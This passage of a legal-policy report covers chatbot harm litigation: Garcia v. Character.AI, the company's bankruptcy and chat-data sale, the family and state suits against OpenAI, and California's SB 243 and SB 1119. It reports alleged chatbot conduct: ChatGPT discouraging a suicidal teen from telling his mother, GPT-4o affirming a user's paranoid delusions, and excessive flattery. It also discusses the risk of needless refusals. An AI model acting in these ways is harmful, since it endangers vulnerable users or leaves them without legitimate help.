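Conway also kept Google in the case. A component's maker can be liable for the finished product if it played a substantial part in integrating the component. Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google, and that Google had supplied specialised computing services that the app needed to run. Conway also let her argue that Google had knowingly helped to distribute a dangerous product, since its own staff had studied the risks of the earlier model. Law professor Eric Goldman points out in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character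 AI Can Proceed* that Conway could not yet consider anything Google did to correct those problems. He has a point, since knowing about risks in one model is weak evidence of knowing that a different company's later app was defective. Google could have argued this once the evidence was in.

The founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them. Conway gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on that point and allowed the founders to raise the argument again afterwards.

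### The free-speech defence

Character.AI's main defence was that the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, barred all of Garcia's claims. If the defence succeeded, it would defeat most lawsuits over what a chatbot tells someone.

A chatbot has no constitutional rights, but people have a right to receive speech as well as to produce it. Conway accepted that the company could assert this right on behalf of its users. The app gives them language, in the form of stories, jokes, advice and declarations of love. An award of damages over language can suppress it as effectively as a legislative ban. For this reason American courts have repeatedly thrown out claims that a film, game or broadcast drove a young person to suicide or murder. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds "a mountain" of precedent on the company's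 side. If publishers had to pay whenever a vulnerable person reacted badly, they would have to limit everybody to what was safe for that person. Garcia also wanted the court to order changes to the chatbots, which would have affected millions of users who had come to no harm.

The company could also use this defence against the idea of a design defect itself. The human mannerisms in Garcia's complaint include characters stuttering, writing "uhm" and insisting that they are real, all of which are lines of dialogue. A court that penalises them is telling a company how to write its characters, even if it calls the problem a design defect.

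Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and characters, and she wanted to know how a chatbot's output does the same. The company had mostly just asserted that it does. She also drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had questioned whether any human makes an expressive choice when a social media platform lets a language model decide which posts to remove. MLex, a legal news service, reports that Conway left open whether the output is speech so the parties could gather evidence.

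*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls Conway's analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she got it wrong. The critics have the stronger argument here. Barrett was writing about a machine that deletes other people's posts, and her doubt was about the speaker's choice. The right that Conway had just recognised belongs to the listener, who may value a story whether or not anyone chose its words.

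However, a finding that chatbot output is speech would not have ended the case. The law already allows some liability for speech, such as fraud, and Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025) reports Garcia's fallback argument that the kind of output that led to her son's death is unprotected. Her stronger reply was that a court can regulate design without regulating content. A judge can require an age check or a button for reporting problems without disapproving of anything a character says, because both work the same way whether the character recites poetry or encourages self-harm.

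The reply works better for some items on Garcia's list than for others. A filter for indecent material necessarily acts on content, and a chatbot's mannerisms are hard to separate from its words. Even a claim about age checks partly depends on content, since a missing age check harms a child only if the child then reads something harmful. Lawmakers and claimants have the strongest case for measures that control who uses a chatbot, how long they use it and how they can get help.

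Free-speech and digital-rights groups wanted an appeals court to take up the question at once. *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), supported an early appeal, as did FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). A defendant in this position needs permission to bring such an appeal. The case settled before any appeals court had ruled on the question.

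### Arbitration and settlement

Other families sued Character.AI after Garcia did, and the company tried to keep at least one of them out of court. Like Garcia, a Texas mother using the name Jane Doe testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025. She said the company had forced her into arbitration by citing terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15, and that those terms limited its liability to $100. Character.AI denied ever claiming such a limit in her case.

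Arbitration is a private hearing before a paid decision-maker whom the parties agree to use instead of a court. Many companies require it in the terms users accept when they open an account. It can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, but the hearing is usually closed, there is no jury, the losing side has very little chance of an appeal, and the decision sets no precedent for later cases. A teenager who clicks "agree" is unlikely to have considered any of this. American law often lets minors cancel their contracts, but the family may first have to argue over whether a judge or the arbitrator decides if the contract is binding.

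In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and other families, but still had to complete the terms. The settlement covered five cases, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprint of a CNN report. When a child has a stake in a settlement, a court often has to approve it. The judge considers whether the deal is fair to the child, without ruling on who was at fault.

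The companies did not disclose what they paid or how they divided the cost. Settling was a reasonable choice for the families, since a payment in early 2026 was worth more than a verdict against a company that would be insolvent by October. But the settlement meant that no court decided the main legal questions: whether chatbot output is speech, whether the app was defective, whether it caused any of the deaths, and whether Google was responsible for a product that another company ran.

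No trial brought the company's internal records into public view either, but some information came out through public officials. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in January 2026 under consumer-protection and other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that when dozens of states later intervened in the bankruptcy, they cited Kentucky's complaint for the company's own count of its American accounts, more than 21.6 million.

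### Why the company failed

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets an insolvent company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. The company owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

Character.AI named possible liability from lawsuits and dealings with regulators among the causes of its bankruptcy, but its running costs look like a bigger one. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing. Its total monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. By August 2026 it had reduced its losses but was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Its larger rivals also spend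 heavily, but they can raise new money or cover the cost from other businesses. The case is therefore poor evidence that lawsuits will bankrupt chatbot companies, though legal costs clearly made Character.AI's finances worse.

Disney opened the bidding with $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property, which the company could still use or license to others. Disney's bid left out the app and the users' conversations, so the company looked for a separate buyer for those. On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, incorporated the day before, and tried to keep the backer's name secret. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge would not approve the bid unless the backer was named. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment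 firm.

### Selling the conversations

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. They said it would hand over the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. Users had confided in the characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Each chat was linked to a profile, and the company had assigned some users a risk score. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that the states quoted the company's privacy policy, in which the company had told users that it did not sell personal information.

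The states mainly feared that the promise would not bind a buyer. They argued that the proposed terms would let a buyer refuse requests to delete data and use the conversations as it liked (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The states had asked for nine conditions on any sale, but the company's 48-page draft contract included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who assesses how a sale would affect users' data.

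The company announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the app, the brand, the AI models and the user data at auction. Smirks and Pangs bid $24.7 million in cash, or more than $32 million with other items included, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. The judge must still approve both sales and has set a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

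In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that the deal is a sale to a data buyer. It says the conversations are moving with the app so that people can keep using their accounts, and that no accounts or data of users under 18 will transfer. That exclusion meets one of the states' most serious objections, though it may miss children who gave a false age at sign-up.

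Deleting the children's conversations would protect their privacy, but it could also destroy evidence. A family that has not yet sued might need those messages to show what a chatbot told their child. Users can download their own data while the app is running, but a parent who doesn't know the conversations took place can't ask for a copy. A court could address both concerns by having a neutral custodian keep the records under seal, available only to the user or to someone with a legal claim.

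### What insolvency means for an injured user

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private lawsuits against the company. Someone with an unpaid claim has to submit it to the bankruptcy process and wait with the other creditors. Lenders whose loans are secured by the company's property are paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy itself and debts with legal priority, such as some wages and taxes. An injured user is normally in the last large group, the unsecured creditors, who share whatever remains. If $10 million were left for $50 million of unsecured claims, a person with a valid claim for $1 million would get $200,000.

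The actual shares are not yet known, but the cash is limited. The two winning bids total $44.7 million. If the company kept losing money at its August rate, it would use up $21 million to $24 million between the filing and 31 December, when it expects to complete the sales.

The new owner of the app is unlikely to make up the difference. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which the company published with the court's approval, says the company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows. Buyers pay more when they don't take on old debts, which leaves more money for creditors. But someone the chatbot harmed in 2024 could see the same app operating under the same name in 2027 and have no claim against its owner for that injury. The new owner would be liable for harm it caused itself.

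People who discover their injury late are in the weakest position. Objections to the sale were due by 18 November 2026, five weeks after the filing. A user who first connects a breakdown with the app in 2027 may find the money gone.

Conway's rulings on Google therefore mattered a great deal in practice, because a solvent co-defendant can pay when the operator cannot. Google joined the January settlement. Claimants against a small operator that rents its model will have the same reason to sue the model's developer. OpenAI, which faces suits of its own, is a much richer defendant. A right to sue one of the many small companion apps may be worth little unless insurance or a compensation fund can pay the claim.

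### What the lawsuits changed

Character.AI became more cautious after the first suits. It added pop-up messages that direct users to mental health resources, and in December 2024 it introduced a separate model for teenagers. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and the ban took effect on 25 November. Teenagers could still make stories and videos. This was a large change for a company whose app had once been rated for ages 12 and over, and the company described its steps as more conservative than those of its peers.

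The lawsuits probably deserve much, but not all, of the credit. By then senators had questioned the company about safety and the FTC had begun its inquiry. The company's older age rating ended in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued.

No court ordered the ban either. The public doesn't know whether the settlements require it. The new owner has said it will maintain the app's safety standards, but that promise is also voluntary unless the judge makes it a condition of the sale.

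### The six questions, after a private lawsuit

1. Who learns of the harm? The family learns first, sometimes only after a death. Once it sues, the operator, the court and the press know too.
2. Who outside examines it? A judge, and a jury if the case reaches trial. Conway ruled only on allegations, and the settlement came before a trial.
3. Who can order a change? A court can, if the claimant wins. Here the company made the changes itself.
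4. Where can the user complain? In court, usually with a lawyer, unless the terms of use send the claim to arbitration.
5. Who pays? The defendants paid an undisclosed amount or agreed to. Anyone still unpaid must share what the bankruptcy leaves, or pursue a solvent company such as Google.
6. Who can obtain the evidence? The claimant's lawyers can demand internal records while the suit lasts. A confidential settlement can keep those records from everyone else.

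## The lawsuits against OpenAI by families and states

OpenAI has far more money than Character.AI had and faces far more lawsuits. By December 2026, one San Francisco judge was handling 33 cases from users and families, and at least ten states had also sued. The cases concern ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers as an assistant for almost any task, so some of the claims are harder to win than claims against a companion app.

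### Why an assistant is a harder target

Character.AI sold conversations with characters, so Megan Garcia could argue that the dangerous relationship was the product itself. OpenAI can reply that it built ChatGPT for schoolwork, code and letters, and that someone who confided in it for months was using it for something else. It can also point to ChatGPT's benefits, because California courts often judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits. Once the injured person has shown that the design caused the harm, the maker has to prove that the benefits were greater. If a feature helps hundreds of millions of people, OpenAI will have substantial evidence of its benefits.

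The families therefore challenge particular features. The petition behind the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which brought the first cases together, lists a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, flattery, a tendency to keep the conversation going, and round-the-clock availability. Availability is a weak basis for a claim because every website has it. Flattery is more promising, since OpenAI was able to withdraw an especially flattering model within days.

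Other suits allege harm from ChatGPT's health advice rather than from a user's relationship with the chatbot. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that kept their daughter alive. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

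Product law has seldom helped people harmed by bad information. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a strict liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it said aeronautical charts were different, since other courts had treated them as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass. A medication schedule written for one patient seems more like a chart than a book, though a judge could easily disagree.

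OpenAI argues more broadly that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict liability (Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)). In a suit over its own chatbot, Google similarly argues that product law is a poor fit for replies that change from one conversation to the next (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)). If the companies win this point, the families will have to rely on negligence instead.

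### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it by November. His parents found the conversations on his phone after his death. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide and discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt, although it also urged him many times to seek help.

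The Raines' case rests on OpenAI's conduct as well as on what ChatGPT wrote. They allege that OpenAI removed a rule that would have ended conversations about suicide, instructed the model to assume users meant well, and cut short its safety testing to release GPT-4o early. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and that the company did nothing. These claims concern decisions made by people, which are easier to call careless than text generated by a model.

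OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT was to blame (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). It said that its terms of use prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and that Adam got around its warnings by pretending his questions were about a fictional character. OpenAI also said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, had found information elsewhere, and had told people around him, who did not respond. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

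OpenAI's argument based on its terms of use looks weak. In California, misuse is generally a complete defence only if the maker could not have foreseen it, and a company that trains its model to respond to suicidal users expects to have such users. But OpenAI's estimate that it has more than a million of them a week came after Adam's death, so the Raines will need earlier internal records to show what the company knew when he died.

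Both sides can cite the 100 referrals, OpenAI as evidence that its safeguard kept working, and the Raines as evidence that the software detected signs of danger more than 100 times and still let the conversation continue.

### Where the California cases stand

California courts can coordinate similar lawsuits by placing them before a single judge. Each plaintiff keeps a separate claim, unlike the members of a class action, but the judge deals with the shared questions once. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 cases, including the Raines', as proceeding No. 5431. Another of the 12 came from Allan Brooks, who had received only stock replies when he complained to OpenAI's support team.

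OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, and the Raines opposed it. Murphy's order halted motions over evidence and further challenges to the legal validity of the complaints until a trial judge took over. This delayed the Raines, who had sued more than two months before most of the others.

In August 2026 the new judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed four lead lawyers for the claimants and a six-member steering committee (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). Microsoft is now a defendant too. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases. The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product was still unresolved, and no jury had heard any of the claims. In large groups like this, judges often send a few test cases to trial first, and both sides use the results to negotiate over the rest.

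Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. Adams's estate sued OpenAI in state court, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. Hagens Berman, the law firm for Soelberg's estate, lists its case as "Motion to Dismiss Denied". Courthouse News reports that Judge Richard Seeborg decided the federal case did not have to give way to the state case, because the state court might not resolve every issue. He did not rule on whether the claims are sound.

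### What a family has to prove

Soelberg's case shows how hard it can be to prove causation. By his estate's own account, his mental health had been declining since 2018. He then spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o, which allegedly told him that he was sane and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him.

His estate must first establish that OpenAI owed him a duty of care, which is easier to show for a user than for someone a user attacks. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument is weaker if a conversation ran for months, because the operator had more chances to notice, or if someone warned the operator directly. Paul Hebert, another claimant, alleges that OpenAI did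 not respond to four notifications about suicide in 2025 (Tech Observer).

The estate must also prove a defect or carelessness. Sterna and colleagues' 30-day test suggests that a conversation lasting months may contain no single terrible reply to show the jury. In that case, an expert would have to explain what a safer chatbot would have done and when. OpenAI may also have changed the model during those months, so the estate must establish which version its claim concerns.

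OpenAI's later safeguards could help show that a safer design was possible. California does not let a claimant use safety measures taken after an injury to prove negligence, but it allows them as evidence in a strict product liability case. That is one reason both sides care so much about whether ChatGPT is a product.

Causation is probably the hardest part of a family's case. The chatbot need not be the only cause, and a defendant who makes an existing illness worse is responsible for the added harm. But the claim fails if the same thing would have happened anyway. Nobody has measured the real figures, but suppose that two in 1,000 people with a certain medical history would die by suicide in a year without using a chatbot, and three in 1,000 would die if they used one. The chatbot would account for one of those three deaths, so a court that knew nothing else would have to conclude that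 any particular death would probably have happened anyway. The odds would favour the family only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk.

Families may have the conversation itself, which is better evidence than statistical averages. If Adam Raine was ready to confide in his mother and ChatGPT talked him out of it, as his parents allege, a jury can read the messages where that happened. Few people who sue over a drug or a cigarette have a record of how the product affected them day to day. The record can also help OpenAI, since it may show that the person had already made a decision or had ignored good advice.

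Harm is harder to measure when the user survives than when the user dies. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a claimant who already had bipolar disorder and says ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions. He would have to separate the harm ChatGPT added from the harm his illness would have caused anyway. If a jury put his total losses at $1 million and attributed 60% of them to the illness, he would get $400,000, or less if the jury also found him partly at fault.

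### Two possible shields for OpenAI

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law covers operators that rent a model as well as the companies that trained it.

AB 316 prevents a company from defending itself by treating its software as an independent wrongdoer, but a family still has to prove the rest of its case. Defendants can argue that the AI did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the injured person shares the blame. OpenAI's arguments against the Raines are much closer to these than to the defense the law bars.

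The other possible defense is Section 230, a 1996 federal law under which an online service may not be treated as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by someone else. This is why people generally can't sue a social network over what a stranger posted there. Anyone responsible for creating information even "in part" counts as a supplier of it.

Under that wording, Section 230 probably does not cover most of what ChatGPT writes. OpenAI's system composes the answer, even though a user supplies the question and other people wrote the training text. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much in 2023, when the Supreme Court heard a case against Google, observing that an AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content. His remark was not a ruling, and appeals courts have had little opportunity to settle the point. OpenAI would have a better argument where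 ChatGPT only quotes a web page. The argument looks weak in a case like the Raines', where the alleged harm came from replies composed for one boy over several months.

### Who holds the conversations

OpenAI keeps users' chats on its servers, but when a user dies, the family may not have the password. The Raines could read Adam's conversations because they had his phone. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son, Mathias, died in Lebanon in April 2026. Lebanese investigators took the boy's devices, and the family went three months without information, according to Focal News. Habib has since joined the California litigation.

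Victims who were not users have even less access to the conversations. Adams's estate alleged that OpenAI refused to hand over Soelberg's full chats, so the estate had to rely on excerpts he had posted online. Releasing a dead man's chats does raise a privacy problem, because they may contain secrets he would not have wanted his own relatives to read, let alone the relatives of someone he killed.

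The law gives families little help before they sue. Most American states have adopted a uniform law on dead people's digital accounts, which lets an executor ask for many records but generally requires the dead person's consent to see the content of messages. Its drafters had email in mind, and it is unclear whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as a message.

A lawsuit gives the family a stronger tool, discovery, which lets each side demand relevant records from the other. In a copyright case brought by newspaper companies, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to share 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. She rejected its privacy objections because a court order also restricted how the newspapers could use the conversations (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). A similar sample could help families show how often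 ChatGPT fails people in crisis, which one person's conversations can't show.

In discovery, the defendant can also ask the family for private information. OpenAI asked the Raines for footage of Adam's memorial services, a list of the people who attended, and the names of everyone who had supervised him in the previous five years. The Raines' lawyer called the requests "despicable". A defendant that disputes causation has a legitimate reason to ask what else was happening in a boy's life, but such questions could deter other parents from suing.

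### The states' lawsuits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit's ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (a claim for harm to the community). The Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of aiding mass shooters, encouraging suicides, addicting children and causing users to lose their critical thinking skills, though the last of these seems very hard to prove.

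Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with their own lawsuits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of deception, alleging that it told parents and the public ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The states also object to the collection of children's data. Their examples of harm range from suicide and dangerous medical advice to bad tax advice. The eight complaints share long identical passages and the same lawyers, so they are not eight independent investigations.

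Texas sued on 23 October under its consumer-protection law and a law on children's online safety (Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026)). Its attorney general, Ken Paxton, was then running for the US Senate with the support of Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI (Klibanoff's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026)). This doesn't make the allegations false, but it does show a weakness of relying on elected officials, who may have their own reasons for choosing a target.

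A state that sues OpenAI for deception does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. It can instead show that OpenAI made misleading claims about safety. The drawback is that the remedy addresses the deception rather than the injury.

Florida and Texas both seek penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The total would depend on what counts as one violation. A thousand violations would cost OpenAI at most $10 million, which is trivial for a company that Texas says is worth more than $1.4 trillion, while a million would cost up to $10 billion. Penalties normally go to the state. Florida is also asking for damages and for OpenAI to surrender profits, but the state's consumer-protection law excludes claims for personal injury and death. Refunds would do little for people who used the free version. An injured user will almost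 certainly still need to sue, although documents that a state uncovers could make that lawsuit easier to win.

Court orders could matter more than the money. Texas wants the court to bar minors from ChatGPT and require independent safety reviews of OpenAI, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims, Seeks ChatGPT Ban* (2026). The Raines asked for similar measures in their complaint, including quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Either case could therefore lead to outside checks that no legislature has required. In *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, The Innovation Attorney considers an order to redesign ChatGPT a more serious risk for the company than having to disclose the investigations to investors.

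Courts can already act quickly on a small scale. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Within about a week a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing in May (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). Locking one account is much simpler than redesigning a product for 900 million people, and a judge will want far more evidence before ordering a redesign.

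### Safer design or more refusals

Supporters of liability argue that a company will make its product safer if it has to pay for the injuries it causes. The timing of OpenAI's parental controls fits this argument. The company announced them the month the Raines sued and introduced them a month later. But it was also facing bad publicity and questions from regulators, so the timing can't show how much the lawsuit contributed.

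The opposite worry is that OpenAI will protect itself by making ChatGPT refuse too much. A person whom ChatGPT harms may sue, but someone who gets a useless hotline number instead of a helpful conversation almost never will, so lawsuits give the company little reason to avoid needless refusals. It has some reason to avoid them because it can lose customers, though a lonely user who gives up on ChatGPT may not have anywhere better to go.

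Nobody has measured this trade-off for chatbots, but medicine offers a comparison. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease. When states limited doctors' liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5 to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. The pressure of lawsuits had apparently led doctors to give treatment that did patients little good. Similar pressure could lead chatbot companies to make their products refer users to crisis services needlessly.

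Evidence from manufacturing is more encouraging. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, 1993) found that companies generally innovated more as liability costs rose from low to moderate levels, and less when they became very high. Chatbots differ from machine tools in many ways, so this supports only the modest conclusion that some liability can improve products, depending on the amount.

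If courts penalise every harmful reply, OpenAI's safest course is to refuse to talk. If they focus on failures such as ignoring repeated warnings, skipping tests or weakening a known safeguard, the company can reduce its risk without abandoning users in distress. The Raines' allegations about internal decisions fit this second approach well. A jury would also need to hear about the people a proposed safeguard would cut off, and OpenAI has a strong incentive to present that evidence.

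Juries may be receptive to claims about design. In March 2026, state juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Those cases are only a rough guide to lawsuits over ChatGPT, which writes its own messages and is much more useful for work and study than social media.

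### Bills that would call a chatbot a product

Legislators could settle by statute whether AI systems are products or services. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in September 2025, would classify them as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective design or missing warnings.

Such a law would spare families a long preliminary fight and give claimants in every state the same starting point. It would help much less with causation, the weakest point in many of the cases against OpenAI. It also could not override the First Amendment, so a company could still argue that a particular claim punishes it for speech. The label would cover the useful parts of an assistant as well as the dangerous ones, so a good bill would need to say how courts should weigh a chatbot's benefits. A good bill would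 also give families a way to obtain the conversations before they have to sue.

### The six questions, when families and states sue OpenAI

1. Who learns of the harm? The family, if it can get at the conversations, and then the court and the press. State attorneys general learn of it through complaints and their own investigations.
2. Who outside examines it? Judge Schulman and the experts each side hires, and eventually perhaps a jury. State investigators can examine OpenAI's conduct across many users.
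3. Who can order a change? A court. One has kept a single account locked, and Texas and the Raines want changes to ChatGPT itself.
4. Where can the user complain? In court, or to a state attorney general, who does not have to take up the complaint.
5. Who pays? OpenAI, if it settles or loses to a family. Penalties won by a state would mostly go to the state.
6. Who can obtain the evidence? Families can demand records through discovery. States can do so before they sue, and in June 2026 New York served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 of them, as Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reports.

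## California's chatbot laws: required audits, a complaint system and the right to sue

The families suing OpenAI have to rely on legal rules developed for other products. California now has two laws specifically about companion chatbots. Senate Bill 243, from 2025, requires operators to prepare for users in crisis and lets injured people sue. Senate Bill 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, adds independent audits and detailed protections for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

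### What SB 243 requires

SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its broad definition of a companion chatbot probably covers ChatGPT.

The law gives users of all ages two main protections. The operator must tell them that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a protocol for preventing messages that encourage suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the user gets a few extra protections, including a reminder every three hours to take a break.

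From July 2027, each operator must send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report describing its protocols and giving the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year. The office will publish the data. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean more users in distress, better detection or more false alarms. It also leaves out users who were in danger and got no referral. An early draft of SB 243 required third-party audits, but the final law does not.

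The version that the California Legislature passed includes a private right of action. Anyone injured because an operator broke the law can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The minimum helps people whose harm is real but hard to measure in dollars. However, the law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a chatbot failed 20 times to refer the same user to a crisis line, a court might award $1,000 or $20,000. It might also award nothing, because the law requires a protocol but doesn't require it to work every time.

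### Whom Adam's Law covers

SB 1119 keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. It exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for education and employers that offer one only to their staff. Every other operator with users in California must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children.

Apps will usually get the user's age from the phone or computer. Under another California law, the operating system asks for the user's age during account setup and tells the app which of four age brackets applies. For the many web browser users this does not cover, the chatbot's operator must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor, which is the standard in California's social media law. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that the state's proposed regulations would allow facial analysis or government identification but would not accept a user's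 own statement of age.

An operator that excludes children must check users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it is exempt from almost all the law's other requirements. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law because it does not allow users under 18. Under the final text, Anthropic would still have to check ages.

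### What operators must do for children

An operator that allows children must assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires the assessment to cover physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasions of privacy and discrimination. The operator must summarise its test results, though the law sets no pass mark, and explain its methods. If it used only publicly available tests, it must justify that choice. It must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds.

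OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT more flattering, would probably have counted as a substantial modification, since it materially changed the chatbot's behavior. OpenAI would then have had to assess the risks to children before launch. But the company would still have chosen the tests, and in 2025 it had none specifically for sycophancy.

The law also sets defaults for children that only a parent with a linked account can change. The chatbot may not draw on past conversations, with an exception for some older teenagers, and the app may not send push notifications. A child can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day.

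Operators must take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from behaving in 14 listed ways with a child. These include encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, discouraging the child from telling an adult about a health problem, flattering the child excessively, and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

If an operator concludes that a child is in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent whose account is linked, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. An operator can therefore comply without telling the parents. This may protect a child whose parents are contributing to the danger, but it will surprise parents who linked accounts to get alerts.

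A separate rule on evidence requires an operator to keep the relevant messages for at least three years if it has alerted a parent, or if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. It must also tell a parent, where practicable, if it has not already done so. The rule does not appear to cover an operator that instead connects the child to a crisis line and never learns what happened next.

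The two laws come into force in stages.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | SB 243's notices, crisis protocols and right to sue |
| 1 January 2027 | Age checks under SB 1119, which also repeals SB 243's extra rules for minors |
| 1 July 2027 | SB 1119's risk assessments, protections for children and duty to keep evidence; SB 243's annual reports |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the Attorney General's complaint system |
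| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first audits of existing chatbots from large operators |
| 1 January 2032 | End of the audit exemption for smaller operators |

Read literally, the laws leave a gap in the first half of 2027, when SB 243's rules for minors will have lapsed and most of their replacements will not have taken effect. The crisis protocol will still apply, and most operators will probably keep the old safeguards rather than remove them for six months.

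### The audit and who gets to read it

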